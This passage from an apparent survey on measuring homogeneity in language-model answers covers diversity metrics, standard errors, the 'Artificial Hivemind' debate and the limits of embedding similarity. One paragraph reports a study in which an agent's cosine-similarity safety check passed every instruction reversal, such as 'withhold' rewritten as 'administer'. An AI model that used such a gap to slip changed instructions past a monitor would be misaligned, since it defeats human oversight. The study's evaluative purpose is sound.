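| Effective number of clusters (one cluster per question) | 3 | 3 |
| Total spread (Rao's quadratic entropy) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Vendi Score | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Effective rank | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The answers have become more alike, and the overall mean, the total spread and the Vendi Score all reflect this. But effective rank goes up, because the large differences between questions have shrunk. The small differences between repeated answers now make up more of the remaining variation, which is more evenly divided among directions.

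Real answers can also have a high effective rank even when they are much alike. Of the 12 metaphor topics in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, "time" was the least varied by mean cosine within models (0.854, the highest of the 12) but the second most varied by effective rank. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and the small differences among them went in many directions. Effective rank is useful for describing the shape of a set, but a high value on its own is poor evidence that the answers differ much.

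Average pairwise distance can also be a misleading measure of diversity. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Putting four points at each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points over the square, which looks more diverse, gives 0.71. Similarly, a model with four very different stock answers could score as more diverse than one with sixteen moderately different answers.

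Mironov and Prokhorenkova also construct a set of three vectors whose Vendi Score falls from 1.941 to 1.916 when one of them moves further from the other two. The score falls because reversing a vector leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so opposite vectors count as one direction. This probably matters little for answers, because the cosine between two answers is rarely far below zero. They also argue that a diversity measure should rise whenever any distance rises, penalise duplicates, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined does all three. They built two that do, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

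In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of groups, the evenness of the group sizes and the distance between groups, one at a time, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. No measure responded to only one of the three. The average pairwise distance did well on simulated vectors, but its correlation with the true order fell by about half on Wikipedia sentences, and the researchers advise against using it. The Vendi Score did better, and graph entropy, which treats the items as a network, did best overall.

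That advice deserves some weight, but it has limits here. The average did reasonably well on two of the three tests when the researchers switched to a larger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Their sets also mixed many topics, so they resemble a cross-question comparison more than repeated answers to one question. An average is practical, too, because it lets researchers separate same-question from cross-question pairs exactly. A reasonable approach is to use averages for that separation and add the Vendi Score or a count of clusters to show whether the answers fall into a few groups.

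### Pairs are not independent observations

The 15 cosines from six answers are not 15 separate pieces of evidence, because each answer is in five pairs and one odd answer changes five cosines. Answers to the same question also share its subject, so if one is about ethanol, another probably is too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines similarity for a fixed prompt as the expected similarity of two answers drawn independently, and notes that the answers may no longer be independent once the prompt varies.

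Treating the pairs as independent makes a score look far more precise than it is. Suppose the cross-question cosines for 500 questions with 16 answers each have a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by the square root of the number of pairs, about 32 million, gives a standard error of about 0.00002. But those pairs come from only 500 questions, so a better approximation uses the average similarity between each question's answers and the answers to all other questions. The standard error is then twice the standard deviation of those 500 averages, divided by the square root of 500. The doubling is needed because every pair involves two questions. If the standard deviation of the averages is 0.03, the standard error is 0.0027, about 150 times larger than the first estimate.

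For same-question similarity, the remedy is to give each question one score and compute the standard error from the variation among those scores. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether language models refer people to professional support, uses five rewordings of each questionnaire item. It similarly averages the results within each of 42 symptom groups and computes the standard error from the 42 averages. The paper calls this method conservative because it treats all results in a group as perfectly correlated. For related questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust to the actual correlation within each group.

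Resampling whole questions, a form of the bootstrap, can give a 95% interval for every score in this section. The software draws *Q* questions at random from the original *Q*, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each question together with their labels. It recalculates the score, then repeats the process several thousand times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, the software should use the same drawn questions for both and record the difference in their scores each time.

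If a draw includes the same question twice, the software must not treat the copies as different questions when it calculates cross-question similarity, because it would then be comparing answers with themselves. With 50 questions, about 2% of the question pairs in a typical draw are copies. Counting them in the first scenario would raise the cross-question similarity from 0.1 to about 0.116.

What to resample depends on how the researchers chose their material, as Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in general terms in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* If they wrote five versions of each question, or several questions about one passage, they should resample whole groups of questions. If they only want to describe a fixed list of questions, the uncertainty comes from sampling the answers, so they can resample answers within each question. A claim about language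 models in general also has to account for the choice of models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* computes intervals for single topics by leaving out one of the 15 models at a time, and intervals for averages over topics from the variation among the 12 topics.

None of this makes up for having few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for intervals, including the clustered ones, fail on small evaluations, and its title sets the threshold at a few hundred data points. Resampling also needs enough questions to draw from. With three questions there are only ten different draws, and three of those repeat a single question, which leaves no cross-question pairs.

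## What a similarity score has to be compared with

An average cosine of 0.8 between answers to one question could mean that a model keeps repeating the same idea, or only that the answers share a topic and a language. To tell these apart, we need a reference level, which is the similarity we would expect if the effect under study were absent. The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* is largely about which reference level to use.

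### The Hivemind measurements

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to search WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, for English requests that allow many good answers. They found 26,070 and chose 100 of them as a test set. One is "Write a metaphor involving time", and another asks for a funny birthday message for a 50-year-old teammate. More than 70 models answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a total probability of 0.9. They encoded the answers with text-embedding-3-small.

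Each model's 50 answers to a prompt form a pool. For the 25 models in the main part of the paper, 79% of pools had an average similarity above 0.8. For the full list of models, the share was about 70%, ranging from 92% for Qwen-Max to 20% for a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2. Very small models tend to give incoherent answers, which would also lower the similarity, so the 20% doesn't necessarily mean that the small model is more imaginative.

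Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The average between DeepSeek-V3 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o was 0.81, not far below the 0.88 between GPT-4o's own answers.

Jiang and colleagues also asked three people per prompt how many reasonable answers it allowed. The models' answers had an average similarity of 0.800 on prompts where at least one person said more than 20, and 0.837 on the others. Rewording made about the same difference in their paraphrase test. Whether a difference of about 0.04 is small depends on how low similarity scores go in practice.

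### Answers to different prompts

The only reference level in the original paper is the similarity of answers to different prompts. A pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a short text on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Rylan Schaeffer and four colleagues at Stanford measured this similarity again for *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. The median was 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 scored above 0.8.

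Schaeffer and colleagues correctly object that any writer who stays on topic, human or machine, scores above this level. The gap between 0.11 and 0.8 shows that the answers depend on the prompt, as expected, but it is little help in judging whether they repeat each other's ideas.

### Different ideas on the same prompt

A stricter reference level is the similarity between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. These answers share everything that the prompt imposes. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways.

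One approach was to cluster the embeddings of the answers to each of 50 prompts, then compare answers from different clusters. The researchers preferred HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups. But for 34 of the prompts it produced fewer than three clusters, produced more than ten, or left most answers out, so they switched to a method that produces a fixed number of clusters, which they set to five. The median similarity between clusters was 0.723, and it barely changed when they used three or eight clusters.

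In the other approach, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer one core idea, without using embeddings. Answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.703.

Both methods have flaws. The clustering uses the same vectors as the similarity score and separates answers that are far apart, which should lower the measured similarity of pairs from different clusters. But if a prompt's answers contain only two ideas, splitting them into five clusters counts many same-idea pairs as different, which raises the figure. The labels avoid the first problem but still depend on how finely the labelling model divides ideas. The two methods gave close results, which is somewhat reassuring.

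| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, original paper | – | 81% | 61% |

For the last row, Jiang and colleagues tried to make the answers more varied by raising the temperature to 2 and using min-p sampling, which here excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Their figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high.

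So there is still a real effect under the stricter comparison. The original pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as the different-idea pairs from clustering, and 3.1 times as often as those from labelling. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratios are only 1.3 and 1.5.

These ratios can make the remaining effect seem smaller than it may be. The original pairs include some that share an idea and some that don't. If 20% of the different-idea pairs exceed 0.8, as in the labelled sample, and every same-idea pair does, then same-idea pairs must make up (0.61 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 51%, of the total to reach 61% overall. If 32% of the different-idea pairs exceed 0.8 instead, the share is about 43%. These are minimums, because some same-idea pairs will fall below 0.8. The calculation also assumes that the rates carry over to the original paper's larger set of prompts and models,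 which may not hold exactly. If the estimate is roughly right, about half of all pairs repeated an idea.

Compared with the stricter level, the effect of rewording may be more important than the raw cosines alone would indicate. If different ideas score about 0.71, then the 0.821 for answers to the same wording in the paraphrase test is only 0.11 above that level. Rewording lowered the score to 0.781, which removed more than a third of the excess.

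A single level of 0.71 is a simplification, because the similarity of answers from different clusters ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 prompts and was above 0.8 for 11 of them. On those 11 prompts, a fixed threshold would routinely classify different answers as near-copies. Comparing each prompt's answers with that prompt's own level would be better, much as Ethayarajh subtracted a separate baseline for each layer of a network. Even within a prompt, the cosine is only a moderate guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair labelled with the same idea had a higher cosine than a pair labelled with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

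### The house-style problem

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the stricter level. They measured it on answers from models, so it already includes any habits of tone, length and phrasing that chatbots share. Subtracting it therefore removes a kind of homogeneity that a reader might well care about.

Comparing answers to different prompts gives a partial check on how much style contributes to similarity. Pairs from the same model had a median cosine of 0.111, and pairs from different models had 0.109. A model's own style therefore adds almost nothing when the topics differ. But a style that all chatbots share would raise both numbers equally, so this check can't detect it. It also doesn't show what style adds when the topic is the same. Measuring that would require answers written by people.

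### One river, not two clusters

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models and described "just two primary clusters", a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the answers' vectors vary most, and plotted only the first two.

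Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. The two plotted directions captured between 25% and 41% of the variation, so the plot did not show most of the differences between answers. Clustering the full vectors gave 4 to 52 clusters, depending on the topic and the method. On 2,150 time metaphors from the original models, most settings also gave more than two clusters, but some deliberately coarse ones gave exactly two. Because the cluster counts vary this much, they are weak evidence for either side.

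Counting the metaphors themselves is more informative. Claude Fable 5 read each answer and recorded everything it compared time to.

| Time is compared to | 15 newer models, all 750 answers | 15 newer models, 617 answers with one metaphor | 43 original models, all 2,150 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| a thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| a weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
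| a sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

The columns for all answers can add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors to choose from. Among the newer models, 132 answers offered several, all from five of the 15 models. As a check, a separate instance of the labelling model relabelled 100 answers from each collection without access to the first labels. The main metaphor it chose for each answer was among those already recorded for all 100 newer answers and for 96 of the original ones. People had labelled only 15 answers, as worked examples.

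The description of two clusters is wrong because one metaphor dominates and no other is nearly as common. Correcting it makes the answers look more alike. Among answers with a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors is 1.9, lower than the 2 that equal clusters of rivers and weavers would give. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration, but they argue that the rare metaphors matter because a better prompt could bring them out. That argument is weaker than it appears, since 26 of the 37 metaphors they found occur only in answers that list several.

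Time is also an unusually favourable topic for the Hivemind claim. When Claude Fable 5 labelled each answer with a single idea, the most common idea appeared in 68% of answers about time, 72% about change and only 23% about nature, with an average of 39% over the 12 topics. Over all topics, the average cosine between answers from the same model was 0.805, so the original paper's basic measurement also holds for the newer models.

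### Which models wrote the most similar answers

Jiang and colleagues also use a measure without a threshold. For each prompt, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, took the 50 most similar to one another, and counted the models that wrote them. The average count was about eight. If each model had its own distinct answers, the count would be one, so they treat eight as a sign that the models converge.

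If the models were interchangeable, the 50 answers would be roughly like a random draw. Each model would have about a 12.5% chance of contributing nothing, so about 22 of the 25 models (25 × 0.875) would be expected to contribute at least one answer. The observed count of eight is closer to one than to 22. The count is still hard to interpret, because nobody has calculated what 25 truly varied writers would score, and people answering the same prompt would presumably overlap too.

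### Rewording the prompt

The original paper concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, because min-p sampling hardly reduced the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is little evidence about other remedies. They add that min-p may not increase diversity. Schaeffer and others had earlier reanalysed the human ratings from the paper that introduced min-p and found no advantage over ordinary sampling.

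The next test varied the prompt. Each of the 15 models wrote 50 metaphors on each of the 12 topics under the plain prompt and under five rewordings. One rewording asked for an original metaphor without clichés. Another told the model to think of what most language models would write and do something else. The most effective rewording began by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

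With the poet prompt, the total spread of the pooled answers rose from 0.34 to 0.44, and their effective rank rose from 44 to 120. The change in spread is better evidence, since effective rank can go up even when answers become more alike. The poet prompt also made answers about a quarter shorter, so longer answers can't explain the gain. All five rewordings increased the average spread within models and in the pool, but the models did not move apart. Under four of the five, the directions of the models' average answers were slightly closer together than under the plain prompt.

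It is less clear whether the answers contained more ideas. Claude Fable 5 labelled samples of 100 answers for each topic, and an idea counted only if at least ten answers shared it. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 under the plain prompt to 4.0 under the poet prompt, but the increase was not statistically significant. The share of answers that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to about 40%.

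The counting rule makes this result hard to interpret. With 20 answers left over, there is room for at most eight ideas of ten answers each, and with 40 left over, at most six. Forty new metaphors that each appeared in only one answer would add nothing to the count. The leftover answers could be new ideas or odd phrasings, and the labels don't distinguish them. The most common idea clearly became less dominant, with its share of the answers that fitted a counted idea falling from 48% to about 34%. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

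### A revision, but no direct reply

Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* on 6 October 2026, the month after the critique appeared. Neither its main text nor its reference list mentions the critique, but several changes address the same points. The revised text describes pairs of unrelated answers as "not a matched baseline", calls the two clusters "two visually prominent regions", and presents changes to training as one part of a solution. The abstract still reports a "pronounced" effect, and the appendix still mentions a river and weaver "dichotomy". The softer wording brings the two sides closer on what the similarity scores can prove, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison.

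### Choosing a level to fit the question

Unrelated answers are the natural reference for cross-question similarity, though a poor one for same-question similarity. If hallucinated answers to different questions have an average cosine of 0.3, that figure should first be compared with the average for randomly paired answers from the same model to the same set of questions, which might be about 0.11 with the encoder used here. The mix of questions also has to match, as the HotpotQA example showed.

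The obvious way to find out whether training made a model repetitive is to compare it with the same model at an earlier stage. Karouzos and colleagues did this with the Olmo 3 versions. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes a similar comparison by sampling several continuations of the same Reddit conversation from each model. Models trained to follow instructions gave much less varied continuations than base models. When an instruction-trained model only chose among candidates, the variety stayed close to the base level. This kind of comparison isolates the effect of training, but it doesn't show that the earlier level was the right one, because some of a base model's variety comes from text that drifts off topic. Jiang and colleagues plan to run their own test on base models but haven't yet done so.

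Claims about human creativity have to be checked against answers from people. When the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, announced that the paper by Jiang and colleagues had won a best paper award at the NeurIPS conference, it suggested that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique ones. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure this. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so people might favour it too, though perhaps less than 80% or 90% of the time. Identical answers don't prove collapse either. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many people would write the same word if asked to complete "as busy as a".

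*Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares word frequencies in human and model answers. The human answers were moderately concentrated, with people using a broad vocabulary but sharing some common associations with travel destinations. The comparison measures words rather than ideas, but it is a reason not to assume that human answers would be maximally varied.

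The claim being tested also determines whose answers should serve as the human reference. Fifty answers from one model could be compared with one answer each from fifty people, or with fifty answers from one person. If the worry is that millions of people will get their metaphors from the same model, the fifty people are the right comparison. If the question is whether a model is a worse brainstorming partner than a colleague, one person's answers are more relevant. In either case, the prompts and answer lengths should be the same, because both affect cosine similarity.

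Collecting human answers has become difficult because paid online participants can have a chatbot write them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and did not use them as a reference. Such contamination would be worse than random noise because it would pull the human similarity score towards the models' score and hide the difference under study. Researchers could check where each answer came from, for example by having people write under supervision, but that is slow and expensive. They could also use text from before chatbots were common, although its writers were rarely answering the same prompt.

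## What embedding similarity captures and what it misses

A homogeneity score is only useful if it tracks how alike readers find the answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* tests this on its 90 pairs of answers, each to the same open-ended prompt. Three people rated how similar each pair was overall, in meaning, and in form.

The cosine between whole answers had a correlation of 0.417 with judged similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation to 0.606. This method finds the most similar sentence in the other answer for each sentence in one, averages those cosines, repeats the process in the other direction, and combines the two averages. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure only shared sequences of words and use no encoder, reached 0.538 and 0.525. Much of the whole-answer cosine's weakness therefore seems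 to come from representing an entire answer as one vector.

The raters agreed only moderately, which limits how well any measure can match their scores. Two raters' meaning scores for the same pair correlated at 0.445. Averaging three raters' scores removes some of the noise, and by the standard formula a perfect measure would then reach a correlation of about 0.84. The embeddings reached 0.417, roughly half of that. Leaving out the pairs with the highest and lowest 5% of cosines may have lowered this correlation. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only 90 pairs, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.57.

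Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with judged similarity in form (0.140). Readers do care about form, which still had a correlation of 0.326 with overall similarity after the researchers controlled for meaning. On a larger set of 500 pairs, the cosine similarity of the embeddings was almost unrelated to whether two answers had similar lengths or used headings similarly. This insensitivity to form is useful if the aim is to measure shared ideas.

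Two answers can have a high cosine similarity even when they disagree on a fact. In one pair, both answers explain what a linear graph is (points joined in a line). The first correctly gives each end point one connection, but the second gives every point two, which describes a loop and contradicts its own example. Their cosine similarity is 0.852, but the raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

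### How close one model is to another

The same paper compares 18 models on 279 prompts, using at least 30 answers per model to each prompt. For each of 25 measures it calculates three average distances: between answers from the same model (*D*intra), between answers from different models (*D*inter), and between pairs drawn at random from all prompts and models (*D*random). Both *D*intra and *D*inter compare answers to the same prompt. The normalised score is

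*N* = (*D*random − *D*inter) / (*D*random − *D*intra)

*N* is 1 if different models' answers are as close as one model's own answers, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, it is (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101) = 0.905, the highest of the 25 scores. For BLEU, it is (0.992 − 0.939)/(0.992 − 0.837), or about 0.34. The researchers conclude that models give similar content in different words. The lowest scores, 0.115 and 0.101, are for stock openings such as "Sure!" and stock closing lines. Some models use these far more than others.

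The 0.905 depends heavily on the random pairs, though. These pairs mostly answer different prompts, so a large part of the score reflects only that the models stayed on topic. The distance between models is still 74% larger than the distance within them. If answers to the same prompt that express different ideas had a distance of 0.3 with this encoder, using that as the baseline instead of 0.895 would lower *N* to (0.3 − 0.176)/(0.3 − 0.101) = 0.62.

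### Are models becoming more alike?

The researchers looked for a trend across 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Distances within models changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those, so newer models repeat themselves more. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those.

Most of the 25 measures concern wording or form, and the largest increase was in the use of closing lines (169%). The four measures that compare content give conflicting results.

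| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Whole-answer embeddings | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| ROUGE-L | +3.2% |
| BLEU | +1.2% |

Sentence matching agreed most closely with human raters, so its rise deserves some weight. But differences in length between models' answers also grew, by 31.5%, and the extra sentences in a longer answer may have no match in a shorter one, so some of the rise could come from length rather than new ideas.

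In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used only embeddings and found that models are converging. They collected answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared models from different providers that came out at about the same time. On the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 test prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both trends were negative in all 1,000 resamples of the models.

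The larger decline comes from ten objects, with one answer per model for each. Each answer was a list of uses, and the researchers embedded the whole list as a single vector. If newer models write longer lists or format them more similarly, cosine similarity could rise without the uses becoming more alike, and resampling the models doesn't rule this out.

Both papers find that embedding distances between models are shrinking, but this can happen just because each model repeats itself more. The average cosine between two models' answers is the dot product of their mean vectors, and those means get longer as each model's answers become more alike. Suppose two models each have a same-question similarity of 0.80, and the cosine between their mean vectors is 0.95. The similarity between the models is then 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If each model's own similarity rises to 0.90 and the directions of the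 mean vectors stay the same, the similarity between the models rises to 0.855. The distance between them falls from 0.24 to 0.145, although their typical answers are no closer than before.

Patel and colleagues can't separate these effects because they collected only one answer per prompt and so can't measure variation within a model. The case that models' ideas are converging is therefore fairly weak, at least outside the Alternate Uses Task.

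### One wrong name, date or "not"

For hallucinations, the most serious weakness of embedding similarity is that changing a single fact in an answer barely changes its vector. If written as full sentences, the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would differ only in the date.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested how embedding similarity responds to changes in fact and changes in wording, using short texts from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and other sources. A language model wrote two versions of each text: a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium surface" for "magnesium surface", and a faithful rewrite in different words. On 8,327 test texts, a small recent encoder gave the near-copy an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with the original and the faithful rewrite 0.827. The near-copy scored higher than the rewrite 99.6% of the time.

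Length explains part of this gap, because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. But even in the quarter of cases where the text grew least, the wrong version scored 0.12 higher on average. Adeola then trained the encoder on such examples, which raised the share of correct rankings from 0.4% to 29%.

Embeddings can also miss differences between numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used encoders on synthetic financial text and found that they were generally poor at capturing numerical detail, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth.

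Embedding similarity detects negation and other reversals less consistently. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a safety check in an AI agent system meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.961, and the check missed all 56 harmful changes in the test.

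Encoders' vectors contain some information about whether an instruction has been reversed, but ordinary differences in wording can easily outweigh it. Reversing an instruction usually keeps most of its words, while restating it replaces most of them. In Frias's material, word overlap was about 72% for natural reversals and 6% for full restatements. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same high overlap, the two best encoders gave the paraphrase the higher cosine about 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder and the task. There were only ten pairs of each kind per task, so these figures are rough. The small encoder in Adeola's study, before its extra training, also gave contradictory sentences a lower average cosine (0.30) than entailed ones (0.52) on a standard dataset in which people wrote the sentences freely.

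Answers that give contradictory invented dates in otherwise identical full sentences can score almost as high on similarity as answers that all give the correct date. The problem is probably smaller for one-word answers, where the wrong name or date is the whole text.

### Similarity as a hallucination detector

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, tried to detect hallucinations in Llama 2's answers to questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They report each detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 5,000 test questions, cosine similarity scored 0.41 and word overlap 0.42. The best probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations,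 scored 0.858.

The similarity baselines apparently compared each answer with the reference answers, not with the model's other answers, so their results are weak evidence about homogeneity. An AUC below 0.5 means the ranking was worse than chance, possibly because a correct refusal to answer an unanswerable question doesn't resemble any reference answer. The probes also had an advantage because they learned from labels by the same judge model that labelled the test set.

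Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, shows more clearly which errors similarity can catch. The detectors compared each answer with a source document. When the false answers were taken from other questions, a detector that combined embeddings with two other scores caught 96% of them without flagging any sound answer. On plausible errors written by ChatGPT, embeddings set to catch about 95% of the errors also flagged every sound answer. GPT-4o-mini, judging the same material, caught 67% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7% of the sound answers. At a similar catch rate, embeddings would still have flagged about 78% of the sound answers. Embeddings can detect answers that belong to another question but are poor at detecting factual errors in answers that stay on topic.

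### Are cosine values arbitrary?

Some researchers doubt that cosines between learned vectors are meaningful at all. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple models of the kind used in recommendation systems. These models learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors (the sum of the products of corresponding entries).

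The dot products between user and item vectors don't always determine the cosines between items. For example, two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first entry of every item vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every user vector by 3, the dot products stay the same, and so do the predictions. But the item vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If the training objective doesn't favour one scaling over another, the cosine between the two items depends on which scaling training happens to produce. Steck and colleagues show an extreme case in which a permissible scaling makes every item perpendicular to every other.

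They proved this only for linear models trained with one of the two objectives they considered. The other objective penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, which allows only one scaling. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not prove this. One remedy they suggest is to train directly on cosine similarity.

SimCSE's training loss is built from cosines, so stretching one entry of every vector would change the loss. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, makes the general argument that if training forces every vector to length 1, the entries can no longer be rescaled freely. Bouhsine lists sentence encoders among the safe cases, but this is too broad, because the original Sentence-BERT was trained to sort sentence pairs into human-assigned categories, with a loss that did not use cosines.

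So the objection mostly doesn't apply to SimCSE. But a well-defined cosine can still be a bad measure of meaning. Even with the scaling fixed, an encoder could give "withhold" and "administer" nearly the same vector.

### Entailment, labelled ideas and single words

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other. The test has to run in both directions because "A person in an orange shirt is reaching up" implies "A person is reaching up", but not the reverse. The input must also include the question, since "3 July" and "15 June" conflict only if they answer the same question.

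Entailment models make mistakes too. In Frias's study, one model separated faithful rewrites from changed instructions with an AUC of 0.83 on one set of texts but only 0.53 on a separately written set. In Sinha's test on ChatGPT's plausible errors, a pair of entailment models wrongly flagged 57% of the sound answers, which is better than the embeddings' 100% but still poor. Neither study compared short factual answers with each other, which should be easier.

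A language model can also read the answers and label the idea in each one, as Claude Fable 5 did with the metaphors about time. *QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to find shared structure. GPT-4o divides each of two texts into segments, replaces specific names with general terms, and writes one or two questions that each segment answers. It then looks in each text for sentences that answer the other text's questions. For example, two stories might give different reasons for deceiving the public, but both would answer the question "Why was the public deceived?"

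Linguistics students provided matches for comparison. This method reached an F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.29 for embeddings. F1 penalises both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1. Asking GPT-4o-mini directly how similar the segments were gave a score of 0.36, so the extra steps added little. None of the methods came close to the students' matches, though the students often disagreed with each other about which sentences answered a question.

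The strictest check is to ask for a single word and count exact matches. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) did this with 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Its third version, from October 2026, asks each of 105 models every question eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked to pick any word, models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

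People also have favourite answers, so Parikh compared the models with published data on the first example people gave in 20 of the categories. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Pooling eight answers from each model could exaggerate the difference, but giving each model one vote didn't remove it. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison isn't exact because the human data came from American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

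The one-word limit can affect which answer models give. When asked to name a painter in one word, they usually answered "Picasso", but without the limit they favoured Vincent van Gogh. Removing the limit made almost no difference when they were asked to name a tree.

The census also provides evidence on whether models are converging. Parikh scored each model by how unlikely its answers were among the other models' answers. Within the six largest providers' series, later models gave more conventional answers, but this trend weakened and was no longer significant when Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships. Answers from GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time, while several of the newest Claude models gave less conventional answers than earlier ones.

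### Matching the measure to the comparison

For repeated answers to a factual question, exact matching is the best choice if the answers are single names, dates or numbers. Two-way entailment is better for full sentences. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 240 runs of an entailment model per question, which is manageable.

For open-ended prompts, similarity should be measured by the ideas in the answers. The most direct method is to have a language model label those ideas, as long as people check a sample of the labels. Sentence matching takes fewer resources and, judging by the 90 rated pairs, works better than cosine similarity between whole answers. Studies that compare models should sample several answers from each model and report similarity within and between models side by side.

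Entailment is little use for measuring similarity across questions, because an answer about the boiling point of ethanol neither implies nor contradicts an answer about a novelist, however much the two have in common. Whole-answer embeddings are more suitable because unrelated answers have low cosine similarity and one wrong date has little effect. But a shared sentence pattern, such as "She was born on … in …", would also raise the similarity, so researchers should compare hallucinated answers with correct answers to the same kinds of question. To find out whether a model reuses invented details, they can extract the name or date from each answer and count exact repeats.

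## Hallucinated answers to the same question

When a model answers one factual question many times, its correct answers usually agree, while its made-up ones usually differ from each other. Hallucination detectors that rely on this pattern can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time, so their usefulness depends on how often models repeat their errors.

### How far wrong answers scatter

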